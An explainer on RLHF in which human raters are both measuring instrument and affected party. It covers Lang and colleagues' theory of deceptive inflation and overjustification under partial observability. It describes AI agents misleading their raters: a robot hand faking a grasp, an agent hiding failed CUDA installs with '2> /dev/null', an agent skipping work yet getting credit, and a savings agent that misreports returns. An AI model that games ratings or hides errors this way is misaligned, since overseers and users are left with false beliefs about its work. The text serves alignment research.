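# Human raters as both measuring instrument and part of the world in feedback training

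## How ratings train a model, and the two roles of the rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks whose goal they cannot write as a formula, such as giving helpful answers. Most people can read two answers and say which is better. Researchers first applied the method at scale to video games and simulated robots, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

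A rater is anyone whose judgments supply the training signal. Companies pay annotators to compare outputs under written instructions, and also collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on replies.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a sequence in which a model imitates example answers, then learns from preferences, then practises on problems whose solutions a computer can check. AI models now supply some of the preference labels, but the leading companies do not publish what share. Preference training still mainly shapes tone, helpfulness and other qualities that a reader must judge because no automatic check exists.

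### From outputs to a trained policy

The standard procedure dates from 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game. For each pair, the person marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour of human time, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips.

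Five years later OpenAI used the same idea to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The model trained on these examples then produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much a contractor would like that answer.

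In the last step, the reward model replaces the contractors. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times without anyone reading the answers. Developers use a reward model because having people score the answers would be far too slow and expensive. They usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from the model it started as, because a policy trained only to raise the score can end up writing nonsense.

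The method works, both by the raters' judgment and by other measures. Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Approval and accuracy often rise together, but problems arise when they don't.

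### What the choice formula takes for granted

To turn recorded choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Work on reinforcement learning often calls a rater who follows it "Boltzmann-rational". If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outputs, the probability that the rater prefers A is

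$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The chance that a rater picks output A over output B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Some versions multiply the difference by a constant, β. The larger β is, the more reliably the rater picks the higher-scoring output.

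Using this formula means treating the rater as a noisy but honest measuring instrument. Each output is assumed to have one underlying strength, which the rater perceives, and mistakes are assumed to be random and to become rarer as the difference in strength between two outputs grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this last assumption was too optimistic, so they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps the probability of choosing the better clip at 95%.

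Random mistakes do little lasting harm, because they cancel out over many comparisons. If raters follow the Boltzmann formula and see everything that happened, then with unlimited data their choices determine the value of every course of events up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from this earlier result and examine what changes when raters see only part of what happened. They acknowledge that real people are not Boltzmann-rational, but consider the assumption optimistic, so they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as in their analysis. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a theoretical finding that inference with the Boltzmann model tolerates quite a range of specific errors in the description of the rater.

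More comparisons do not correct mistakes that all lean the same way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical example. Raters always see that an action of type A is worth 1. In 40% of cases they recognise that an action of type B is worth 10, and in the other 60% they overlook its merit and count it as 0. Most comparisons therefore favour A, even though the raters' own average for B is 4, and collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

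### Three quantities that can come apart

Suppose a user asks for a short program that checks whether a year is a leap year, and the policy writes two. Program A applies the full calendar rule but is awkward to read. Program B comes with a tidy explanation but counts every year divisible by four as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900. A rater who has a few minutes tests both programs on 2023 and 2024, gets the right results from each, and prefers B.

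The true objective is a correct program, so A succeeds and B fails, but B gets the higher human rating. The reward model's score predicts such ratings. After training on many similar choices, the model might score A at 0.3 and B at 1.5, which corresponds to a prediction that 77% of raters would pick B. It may also have learned the general pattern that tidy explanations win, and apply it to programs that nobody has tested.

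Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call the three quantities the oracle reward, the human reward and the proxy human reward. The oracle reward is too expensive to train on because establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. The human reward reflects the weaknesses of hurried raters, and the proxy inherits those weaknesses along with any errors the reward model adds.

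A policy can exploit the reward model's errors without fooling anybody. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words because the reward model happened to learn to score those words highly. Anyone who reads the output rejects it immediately, which is why Wen and colleagues consider this kind of failure less harmful. Program B is worse in that respect because the rater, who is supposed to be the safeguard, approved it.

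Casper and colleagues make the general point that reward models learn what people approve of, which is not always what benefits them. They count the fact that people can be misled as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, one that better execution can ease but only a different method or outside safeguards could fully address.

### Instrument and part of the world

A rater acts as an instrument by reporting on the quality of a model's output, much as a thermometer measures temperature. The rater is also a person who reads the output and may believe, feel or do something different afterwards.

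When a wrong answer about a drug dose convinces a rater, it corrupts the measurement and also changes the world, because the rater now holds a false belief about the dose. Ordinary instruments do not raise this difficulty. A candle under a thermometer spoils the reading but does not harm the room.

The standard mathematical description of feedback treats the rater only as a measuring instrument. In the version that Casper and colleagues give, feedback depends on a fixed human, the example on the screen and some random noise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the evaluation. The system's actions can change this state, and the same event can then earn a different reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make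 the same point in physical terms in *Specification gaming*, a survey of systems that meet the letter of their objective but miss its purpose. They note that every objective is stored somewhere, whether as code on a computer or as "preferences stored in the head of a human", and that a system acting in the real world may be able to alter it. For example, a traffic service could satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

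The first well-known case of a misled rater involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. *Learning from human preferences*, the OpenAI post that announced the 2017 method, reports that the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, which looks much like a grasp in a flat image. Raters mistook it for one and rewarded it, the reward model was trained on their choices, and training the policy against that model reinforced the behaviour.

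All three quantities are visible here: the hand held nothing, the raters approved, and the score followed their approval. OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators", but the policy need not have intended to, since training favours whatever wins comparisons. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, locate the fault in the raters' belief. The raters were right that grasping the ball is good, and wrong only about whether it had happened. OpenAI's remedy addressed that mistake by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

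The robot hand is a limited example. It is one case with a short animation, and OpenAI did not report how often it fooled raters. The raters' false belief was about a simulated ball and had no consequences outside the task. A language model's outputs concern medicine, money and the reader's own opinions, and they are in language, which people also use to persuade each other.

### When the policy can reach the rater

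Raters read each output before judging it, so every rating involves some influence on the rater. How much the policy being trained can influence people depends on when the ratings are collected. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses an existing set of preferences, from online RLHF, in which developers collect more preferences during training.

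In offline training, the reward model is frozen. The annotators have finished their work, so nothing the policy writes during training can change what they believe or want. But the scores still reflect their past susceptibilities. If annotators tended to trust answers with many citations and seldom checked them, the reward model will keep scoring such answers highly, and the policy can become more convincing with no person present. The policy begins to affect people at release, though it may not mislead them. Wen and colleagues point out that the policy trains against the score and never directly against the rater, so a trick that works on the reward model misleads people only if it also works on them.

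In online training, developers show the current model's outputs to live readers and use their reactions to train it further. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the labelling and training steps continuously, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons used outputs from the earlier models trained by imitation. Repeated rounds have since become common because preference data works best when the outputs being compared come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

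The policy is closer still to its raters when they are its users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot that predicts whether a user will give a reply a "Love Reaction", which users can add by pressing and holding the message. It is used alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, and the helpfulness model relies on comparisons by expert annotators. An annotator follows instructions, often earns a fixed sum per item, which rewards haste, and rarely has a personal stake in the answer. A user asked the question, may act on the reply, and comes back the next day. Users may also know less about how the reply was produced. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a user rates a ChatGPT reply with a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages it consulted.

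Annotators can also change over time. One of the field's open questions, according to Lambert, is how hours of repetitive labelling shift a person's preferences. The standard formula, however, treats each comparison as independent of the one before.

Freezing the reward model can also cause problems. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their feedback at the start of training, one agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced very long volleys. They concluded that feedback must be "intertwined with RL rather than provided statically". A frozen reward model is least accurate on unfamiliar outputs, and optimisation pushes the policy towards them. New labels correct these errors only while people can recognise them. Casper and colleagues warn that overvalued features become steadily more common in newly collected data, while undervalued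 ones disappear.

Retraining does not necessarily undo an influence that has already changed a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues observe that the person may state the new preferences at the next round. In their view, even the usual arrangement, in which annotators judge finished outputs, can reward a model for winning annotators over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts.

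Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. It is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is a person's opinion, which the policy's outputs help form.

Three questions follow. First, what does theory predict when training rewards the appearance of success, and when does it predict deceptive inflation, which is behaviour that increases the rater's overestimate of the outcome? Second, what have researchers observed in experiments and in systems in everyday use? Third, when an output misleads its rater, has the model tampered with the measurement, or only done well on a target that was flawed from the start?

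## Theory: a rater who sees only part of what happened

The results that support RLHF assume that the rater sees everything the model did. This assumption suits a short answer on a screen, but not an agent that searches the web, runs commands and edits files. A person rating such an agent usually sees a log, a summary or the finished product. Researchers use the term partial observability for cases where the rater sees only some of what the model did or of what resulted.

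Lang and colleagues analyzed ordinary RLHF under partial observability. They kept the standard theory's other convenient assumptions, so any failure they found comes from the rater's limited view.

### From events to ratings

Lang and colleagues treat the world as moving through a sequence of states, written $\vec{s}$. A state might record which programs a computer has installed and which attempts have failed. Each state has a reward that reflects what the rater cares about, and the return $G(\vec{s})$ is the sum of the rewards along the way. A policy's true value is the average return of the sequences it produces:

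$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s} \sim \pi}\left[G(\vec{s})\right]$$

$J$ is the true objective. The policy sees the full state of the world when it acts, but the rater sees only a sequence of observations, $\vec{o} = \vec{O}(\vec{s})$, where $\vec{s}$ is the sequence of states. Each state produces one observation, such as a line in a log or no line at all. Very different sequences of states can produce the same observations.

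The rater therefore has to guess. $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability that the rater gives to the sequence $\vec{s}$ after seeing $\vec{o}$. Lang and colleagues collect these probabilities in a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, the belief model, with a row for every possible series of observations and a column for every possible sequence of states. Each row adds up to 1, but the beliefs do not have to be sensible. Multiplying the matrix by the returns gives the value the rater expects:

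$$(\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s})$$

For example, a rater who sees an empty log might think it 70% likely that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, and 30% likely that it failed and concealed the error, which is worth −5. This rater values the empty log at −1.5.

When comparing two outputs, the rater follows the usual formula, with expected values in place of actual ones:

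$$P(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}\,') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left[(\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(\vec{o}) - (\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(\vec{o}\,')\right]}}$$

Like the people who rated the robot hand, this rater can be wrong only about what happened.

### Why training maximises how good things look

Developers who fit a reward model in the ordinary way take no account of the rater's beliefs. They use the standard formula, which attributes each choice to the actual returns of the two sequences. Suppose they have so many comparisons that they know every choice probability $P$ exactly. They can then run the formula backwards and recover the difference between any two scores. If $\tilde{G}$ is the return they infer, then

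$$\tilde{G}(\vec{s}) - \tilde{G}(\vec{s}\,') = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P}{1 - P} = (\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(\vec{O}(\vec{s})) - (\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(\vec{O}(\vec{s}\,'))$$

The left-hand side is what the developers think the choices reveal, and the right-hand side is what produced the choices. Now hold $\vec{s}\,'$ fixed as a point of reference. The inferred return of every other sequence is the value the rater expected on seeing it, plus a constant that makes no difference to which policy is best. Lang and colleagues call this quantity the observation return, $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = (\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(\vec{O}(\vec{s}))$. Training then favours the policy with the highest average observation return:

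$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s} \sim \pi}\left[G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\right]$$

Writing both objectives as sums over sequences shows how they differ:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^{\pi}(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s}) \qquad\qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} Q^{\pi}(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s})$$

Here $P^{\pi}(\vec{s})$ is how often the sequence happens under the policy, and $Q^{\pi}(\vec{s})$ is the average probability the rater assigns to it while watching that policy's outputs. The rater's real values, $G$, appear in both sums. Ordinary RLHF raises the value of what the rater believes happened, whether or not it actually happened.

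The derivation requires deterministic observations, so that a given state always looks the same to the rater. If observations are random, each choice probability is an average over several possible views, and inverting the formula no longer yields $G_{\text{obs}}$. The problem does not depend on having a separate reward model, since Lang and colleagues extend it to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Lang and Forré, who study how to recover the true objective from such feedback, also find that classical RLHF infers $G_{\text{obs}}$.

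### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can be wrong about a sequence in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^{+}(\vec{s}) = \max\left(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})\right) \qquad E^{-}(\vec{s}) = \max\left(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\right)$$

Averaging over the sequences a policy produces gives $\bar{E}^{+}(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$.

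These errors have familiar counterparts when every answer is either right or wrong. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the rater accepts or rejects each answer, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Dividing it by the share of answers that are wrong gives the false positive rate. If training raises acceptance without making more answers correct, raters must be accepting more of the wrong answers or rejecting fewer of the right ones.

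A policy $\pi$ shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, if it increases the overestimation error and also looks better:

$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) > \bar{E}^{+}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It shows overjustification if it reduces the underestimation error but does worse in reality:

$$\bar{E}^{-}(\pi) < \bar{E}^{-}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

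Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes but takes the whole hour. The adviser ends up better informed, but the two never discuss what to do next.

Neither definition mentions intent. When Filan asked about this in the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, said the group wanted a definition that ignored the agent's internal reasoning. A policy that learns a trick by trial and error, as the robot hand did, therefore counts as deceptive. The rater ends up with the same false belief whether or not the trick was deliberate, though many people would call only a deliberate trick deceptive.

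The definitions need a reference policy because almost any policy leaves people ignorant of something. In Emmons's example, an agent that does nothing leaves its user unable to name anyone on page 79 of the phone book, but nobody would call that deception. Lang and colleagues therefore count only errors about reward, and define both failures by comparing the trained policy with the one that is truly best. In one of their examples, RLHF chooses a truly optimal policy even though the rater overrates it. In another, it chooses a policy that is worse than the best one even though the rater underrates it.

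The central result, Theorem 4.5, has three conditions:

- Observations are deterministic.
- The policy $\pi^{*}$ maximises $J$ but does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$.
- The policy $\pi^{*}_{\text{obs}}$ maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but does not maximise $J$.

Under these conditions, $\pi^{*}_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^{*}$.

The proof is short. For any policy, the amount by which it looks better than it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation:

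$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Moving from $\pi^{*}$ to $\pi^{*}_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left-hand side grows. The right-hand side must grow too, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. Rising overestimation is deceptive inflation because the policy also looks better, and falling underestimation is overjustification because the policy is also worse.

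*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. The evaluation error is the left-hand side of the equation above. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference between their true values.

The theorem is close to an accounting identity, which makes it very general but limits what it can predict. It does not estimate how often the two objectives favour different policies, or how much value is lost when they do. RLHF is relevant to the argument only because it maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Emmons suggested to Filan that the same trade-off arises whenever something maximises a person's estimate of how well things are going, and the proof supports this. The theorem would apply equally to a manager who tried several systems and kept the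 one that looked best. It concerns policies that are fully optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$, and Emmons said the group had not analysed whether training reaches them.

### Hiding a failed installation

The main example in the paper is an agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which always succeeds and is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5, since a failed installation may break something else. Let $p$ be the chance of success.

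The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, and the log then records whether it succeeded. It can also add `2> /dev/null`, which discards error messages, so the log still shows a success but not a failure. The rater dislikes hidden failures even more than visible ones, so a hidden failure loses an extra $r$ points.

Suppose the log shows that the drivers went in and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or it failed and hid the error, for a total of $-4 - r$. The rater's suspicion, $p_{\text{hide}}$, is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure. The rater therefore values this log at

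$$(1 - p_{\text{hide}}) \cdot 1 + p_{\text{hide}} \cdot (-4 - r) = 1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$$

An openly logged failure earns a rating of −4. The two ways of installing CUDA look identical when the installation succeeds, so only the failures matter to the comparison between them. Hiding pays if the silent log earns more than −4:

$$1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r) > -4 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

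The threshold does not depend on the chance of success. If $r = 1$, it is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure still values the silent log at −3.8, slightly more than an honest error message. The threshold falls as the rater's dislike of concealment grows, to 50% if $r = 5$ and 20% if $r = 20$.

With even odds of success and $r = 1$, the formulas of Lang and colleagues give these values for what the agent does after installing the drivers:

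| Policy | True value $J$ | $J_{\text{obs}}$ at 50% suspicion | $J_{\text{obs}}$ at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The rater overestimates that policy by 1.5 points on average but does not overestimate the honest policy, so this is deceptive inflation. At 90% suspicion, RLHF selects the honest policy, which is also the best one.

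More suspicion does not always help. If the chance of success is below one in three, the agent should install the drivers and stop. With a 10% chance, and again $r = 1$, stopping is worth 1 point, trying openly is worth −2.5, and trying while hiding errors is worth −3.4. A rater with 90% suspicion cannot tell an agent that stopped from one that failed in secret, and rates stopping at −4.4. Trying openly now looks best to the rater, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, to prove that it is not hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it leaves the agent 3.5 points worse off than stopping would.

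A less suspicious rater does not solve the problem either, because at 50% suspicion the agent hides its errors again. No level of suspicion makes stopping the agent's best option, since a hidden attempt looks exactly like stopping when it fails and far better when it succeeds.

### Paying to be believed

In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal NumPy installation records errors but records nothing when it succeeds. With a "verbose" option, the agent also records success, in a long log that the rater would rather not read. Installing Python earns 1 point, adding NumPy earns 5 more, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and verbose output after a success subtracts $r$.

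Silence now has an innocent and welcome explanation. Let $p_{\text{default}}$ be the rater's confidence, on seeing nothing about NumPy, that the agent installed it quietly. Skipping NumPy produces the silent log every time, so it earns a rating of $1 + 5p_{\text{default}}$. The verbose installation earns $p(6 - r)$. Skipping therefore beats verbose logging if

$$p_{\text{default}} > \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}$$

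With even odds and $r = 1$, the threshold is 30%. The quiet installation is truly best, at 3 points, followed by the verbose one at 2.5 and skipping at 1. A rater who is 10% confident rates the quiet installation at 0.75, the verbose one at 2.5 and skipping at 1.5. The agent therefore turns on verbose logging to show that it did the work, although this is truly worth half a point less than the quiet installation. A rater who is 90% confident rates the three policies at 2.75, 2.5 and 5.5, in the same order, so the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it.

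The best policy never gets the highest rating, whatever the rater believes. Skipping the installation always earns the rating for silence, but a quiet installation earns it only when it succeeds.

A different way of choosing between outputs would not necessarily help. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three actions and let the rater choose between observations with any probabilities. The best action usually looks the same as a mediocre one, but occasionally ends in a visibly different result that the third action always produces. Results that look the same must get the same score. If that score is higher than the score for the visibly different result, the mediocre action scores highest because it never produces that result. If it is lower, the third action scores highest. No pattern of choices gives training a reason to prefer the best action.

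The case of the confident rater also shows a weakness in the term "overjustification". The agent that skips NumPy meets both definitions, because it inflates the rater's estimate and also lowers the underestimation error from 0.25 to 0, while reducing true value. But the error falls without the agent justifying anything, because the rater used to slightly undervalue some successful installations and there are no longer any. The formal category therefore includes agents that avoid work whose quality is hard to see, as well as the student whose reports are too long.

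When an agent goes out of its way to inform people, the information may be worth some loss of performance. Filan said he rather liked the idea of a system that takes pains to show what it is doing, since its developers could use that information to improve the next one. Emmons agreed that overjustification is more a loss of performance that comes with caution than a new danger. He also described it as a counterweight within RLHF, because the pressure to look good sometimes pushes a policy to correct a rater's false belief.

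### How the simulations compared

Lang and colleagues checked their thresholds by simulation. They calculated an artificial rater's choice probabilities for every pair of possible sequences, fitted a reward model to them, and computed the best policy for that model. They fixed the odds of success at 50% and varied the penalty and the rater's beliefs. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the policy matched the formula in all but four settings, where the agent used verbose logging although the formula predicted skipping.

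The four exceptions probably arose because the simulated reward model had to give each state a single score. The artificial rater's choices imply that a NumPy error lowers the score by 1 point if it comes at the very start, but by $1 + 5p_{\text{default}}$ points if it comes after Python, where it replaces a silent log that the rater overvalues. One score cannot match both figures, and a compromise makes silence look a little worse than the theory assumes. The CUDA example avoids this conflict because Lang and colleagues assumed the same suspicion at both stages.

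These simulations confirm the algebra. They are no evidence about people, since the researchers chose the artificial rater's beliefs themselves.

### A rater who knows the policy

Suppose the rater knows exactly which policy produced the output, understands how the environment works, and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ then equals $J$, even if the rater observes nothing. The rater may still misjudge a particular sequence, but the errors cancel on average across the sequences the policy produces. In the CUDA example, a rater who knows that the agent hides errors reads the silent log as a failure worth −5. With even odds, the policy's rating falls from 4.5 to 3, which is its true value.

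Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues reach a related result in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), which studies assistants whose actions directly affect what the person sees. A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If the assistant interferes with the evidence, this person is less certain but not systematically misled.

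Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. Ordinary raters compare outputs while the policy is still changing, and they cannot know what it will become. The proof also requires the rater to interpret the same log differently depending on which policy produced it, whereas $G_{\text{obs}}$ gives each sequence one score.

A rater who is well calibrated in general may still be unable to tell good work from bad. Emmons described a robot that works in a room without a camera. A person might have a perfectly accurate idea of what robots usually do in there but not know what this one did. The robot might then risk dropping a clean porcelain plate by carrying it out to prove that it washed the dishes.

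The rater's suspicion and the trained policy also depend on each other. Filan pointed out that a person who thinks deception is 80% likely may get a system that overjustifies, while one who thinks it is 1% likely may get a system that deceives. The person's belief is correct only if it produces a policy that matches it. Emmons said the group had considered treating the belief as a strategic choice, since some beliefs lead to better policies than others. In the CUDA example, when installation has an even chance of success, a rater convinced that silence always means concealment gets an honest agent, and so never sees the silent log that might test the conviction. When the chance of success is 10%, the same conviction leads to repeated, pointless installation attempts.

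### What the model leaves out

The analysis assumes a rater with fixed values and no memory, so it describes the rater as a faulty instrument but hardly at all as part of the world. In the model, a policy can exploit what the rater already tends to believe, but it cannot make the rater more trusting or change what the rater wants. Analyzing raters whose values change requires a different theory.

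In the analysis, the false belief also has no consequences of its own. *RLHS* (2025) criticises the analysis for counting only the user's benefit during the interaction and ignoring what the user does next. For example, someone who wrongly believes that CUDA is working may spend a day on experiments that cannot run.

Giving the person a decision to make can reverse the incentive, provided the assistant shares the person's goal. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log, the person's best choice is not to run it, which scores 0. If the assistant switches logging on, the person runs the experiment only when CUDA works, for an average of half a point. The best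 assistant therefore reveals its errors. An agent trained on ratings has no such reason to reveal them, because the rater only scores the log and never has to rely on it.

Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. This leaves out agents that report their own results, such as a system they mention that manages someone's savings and says the money is growing when it is not. The omission is serious because language models constantly report on their own work.

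The basic accounting holds without this assumption. Li and colleagues let the observation depend on the entire course of events, including the agent's actions, and the same inequality holds. Describing how people respond to reports the agent writes itself is harder. In the installation example, a log line has a fixed relation to what happened, apart from one known trick, but an agent that writes its own report can vary the wording until it finds a version that raters believe.

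Many raters of language models see the complete answer but lack the time or expertise to judge it. Emmons told Filan that the authors had this case in mind too. A chess program that searches ten times further than its opponent in effect has information that its opponent lacks, even though both have the same board position. By the same reasoning, two pieces of code that a hurried rater cannot tell apart count as the same observation. The comparison is plausible, but the paper contains no theorem about limited reasoning.

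The belief matrix is an idealisation because it has a column for every possible course of events. This is manageable for eight sequences of installation steps, but Lang and colleagues acknowledge that in a complex environment people form beliefs only about certain features of what happened, such as whether the program works. Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand do not carry over to the open-ended tasks language-model agents now perform.

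## Theory: correcting for what the rater believes

A rating judges what the rater believes happened, but ordinary training treats it as a judgment of what actually happened. If developers knew what raters believed, they might be able to correct for it, as a cook can correct for a scale that reads 50 grams too heavy. In Lang and Forré's example of the robot hand, developers who know that raters mistook a hand in front of the ball for a grasp can count the approval in favour of grasping.

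Lang and colleagues ask how much this correction can achieve in the best case, when developers have unlimited comparisons and know exactly what the rater saw and believed. The change to training is small. For each candidate return function, belief-aware training uses the belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$ to predict how a rater with those values would judge each log, then keeps the candidates whose predicted judgments match the rater's actual choices.

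### What the ratings leave open

More than one candidate may survive. Lang and colleagues call a return function feedback-compatible if a rater who held it, with the same beliefs, would make exactly the same choices. Their Theorem 5.2 describes all such functions. If $G$ is the true return function, then $\tilde{G}$ is feedback-compatible exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c \quad \text{with} \quad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

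The constant $c$ is harmless because it raises every return equally. The change $G'$ has to meet two conditions:

- It lies in $\ker \mathbf{B}$, the kernel of the belief matrix. This means that for every log, the gains and losses cancel out when weighted by the rater's beliefs.
- It lies in $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, the image of the map $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ that adds up the rewards of single states. This means that some set of rewards for single states produces it.

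Lang and colleagues call the set of changes that meet both conditions the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine the return function up to a constant, as they do for a rater who sees everything. Otherwise, rival return functions lead to the same choices, so more ratings cannot distinguish between them.

The CUDA example shows how this happens. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and it is worth 10 points either way. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks it 80% likely that the agent ran the normal installation and 20% likely that it suppressed errors. The following two goals then produce the same rating:

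| Goal | Success, normal installation | Success, errors suppressed | Value the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| True goal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rival goal | 5 | 30 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 |

A policy trained on the rival goal will suppress errors even though the developers described the rater's beliefs perfectly. A much smaller difference in value between the two kinds of success would be enough. If success and failure are equally likely and a hidden failure carries a one-point penalty, suppressing errors has the higher expected reward whenever the second kind of success is worth over one point more than the first under the inferred goal.

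### Why the logging example has a solution

In the NumPy example, only the silent log is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped after installing Python or also installed NumPy quietly. The return for stopping can be inferred from the other logs. If doing nothing has a return of 0, the rater's choices imply a return of −1 for an immediate NumPy error and 0 for a Python installation followed by a NumPy error. The error therefore lowers the return by 1, so installing Python must raise it by 1, and stopping after Python must have a return of 1. This inference works because a return is the sum of the rewards for individual states.

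The value of the quiet installation, $V$, follows from the rating of the silent log. A rater who is 90% confident that silence means success values that log at 5.5 points, so

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times V = 5.5$$

which gives $V = 6$, the true value. The calculation would fail for a rater who never considered a quiet installation possible, since the ratings would then contain no information about its value.

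In the CUDA example, the two kinds of success occur at the same point in the sequence and always produce the same log, so no other comparison can distinguish them.

Two events that look identical can still be distinguished if the rater's uncertainty about them varies. Lang and colleagues construct a case with two hidden states that tend to last for different lengths. A rater who knows this assigns different odds to them after a short gap than after a long one. The two ratings then give two equations, enough to determine both values.

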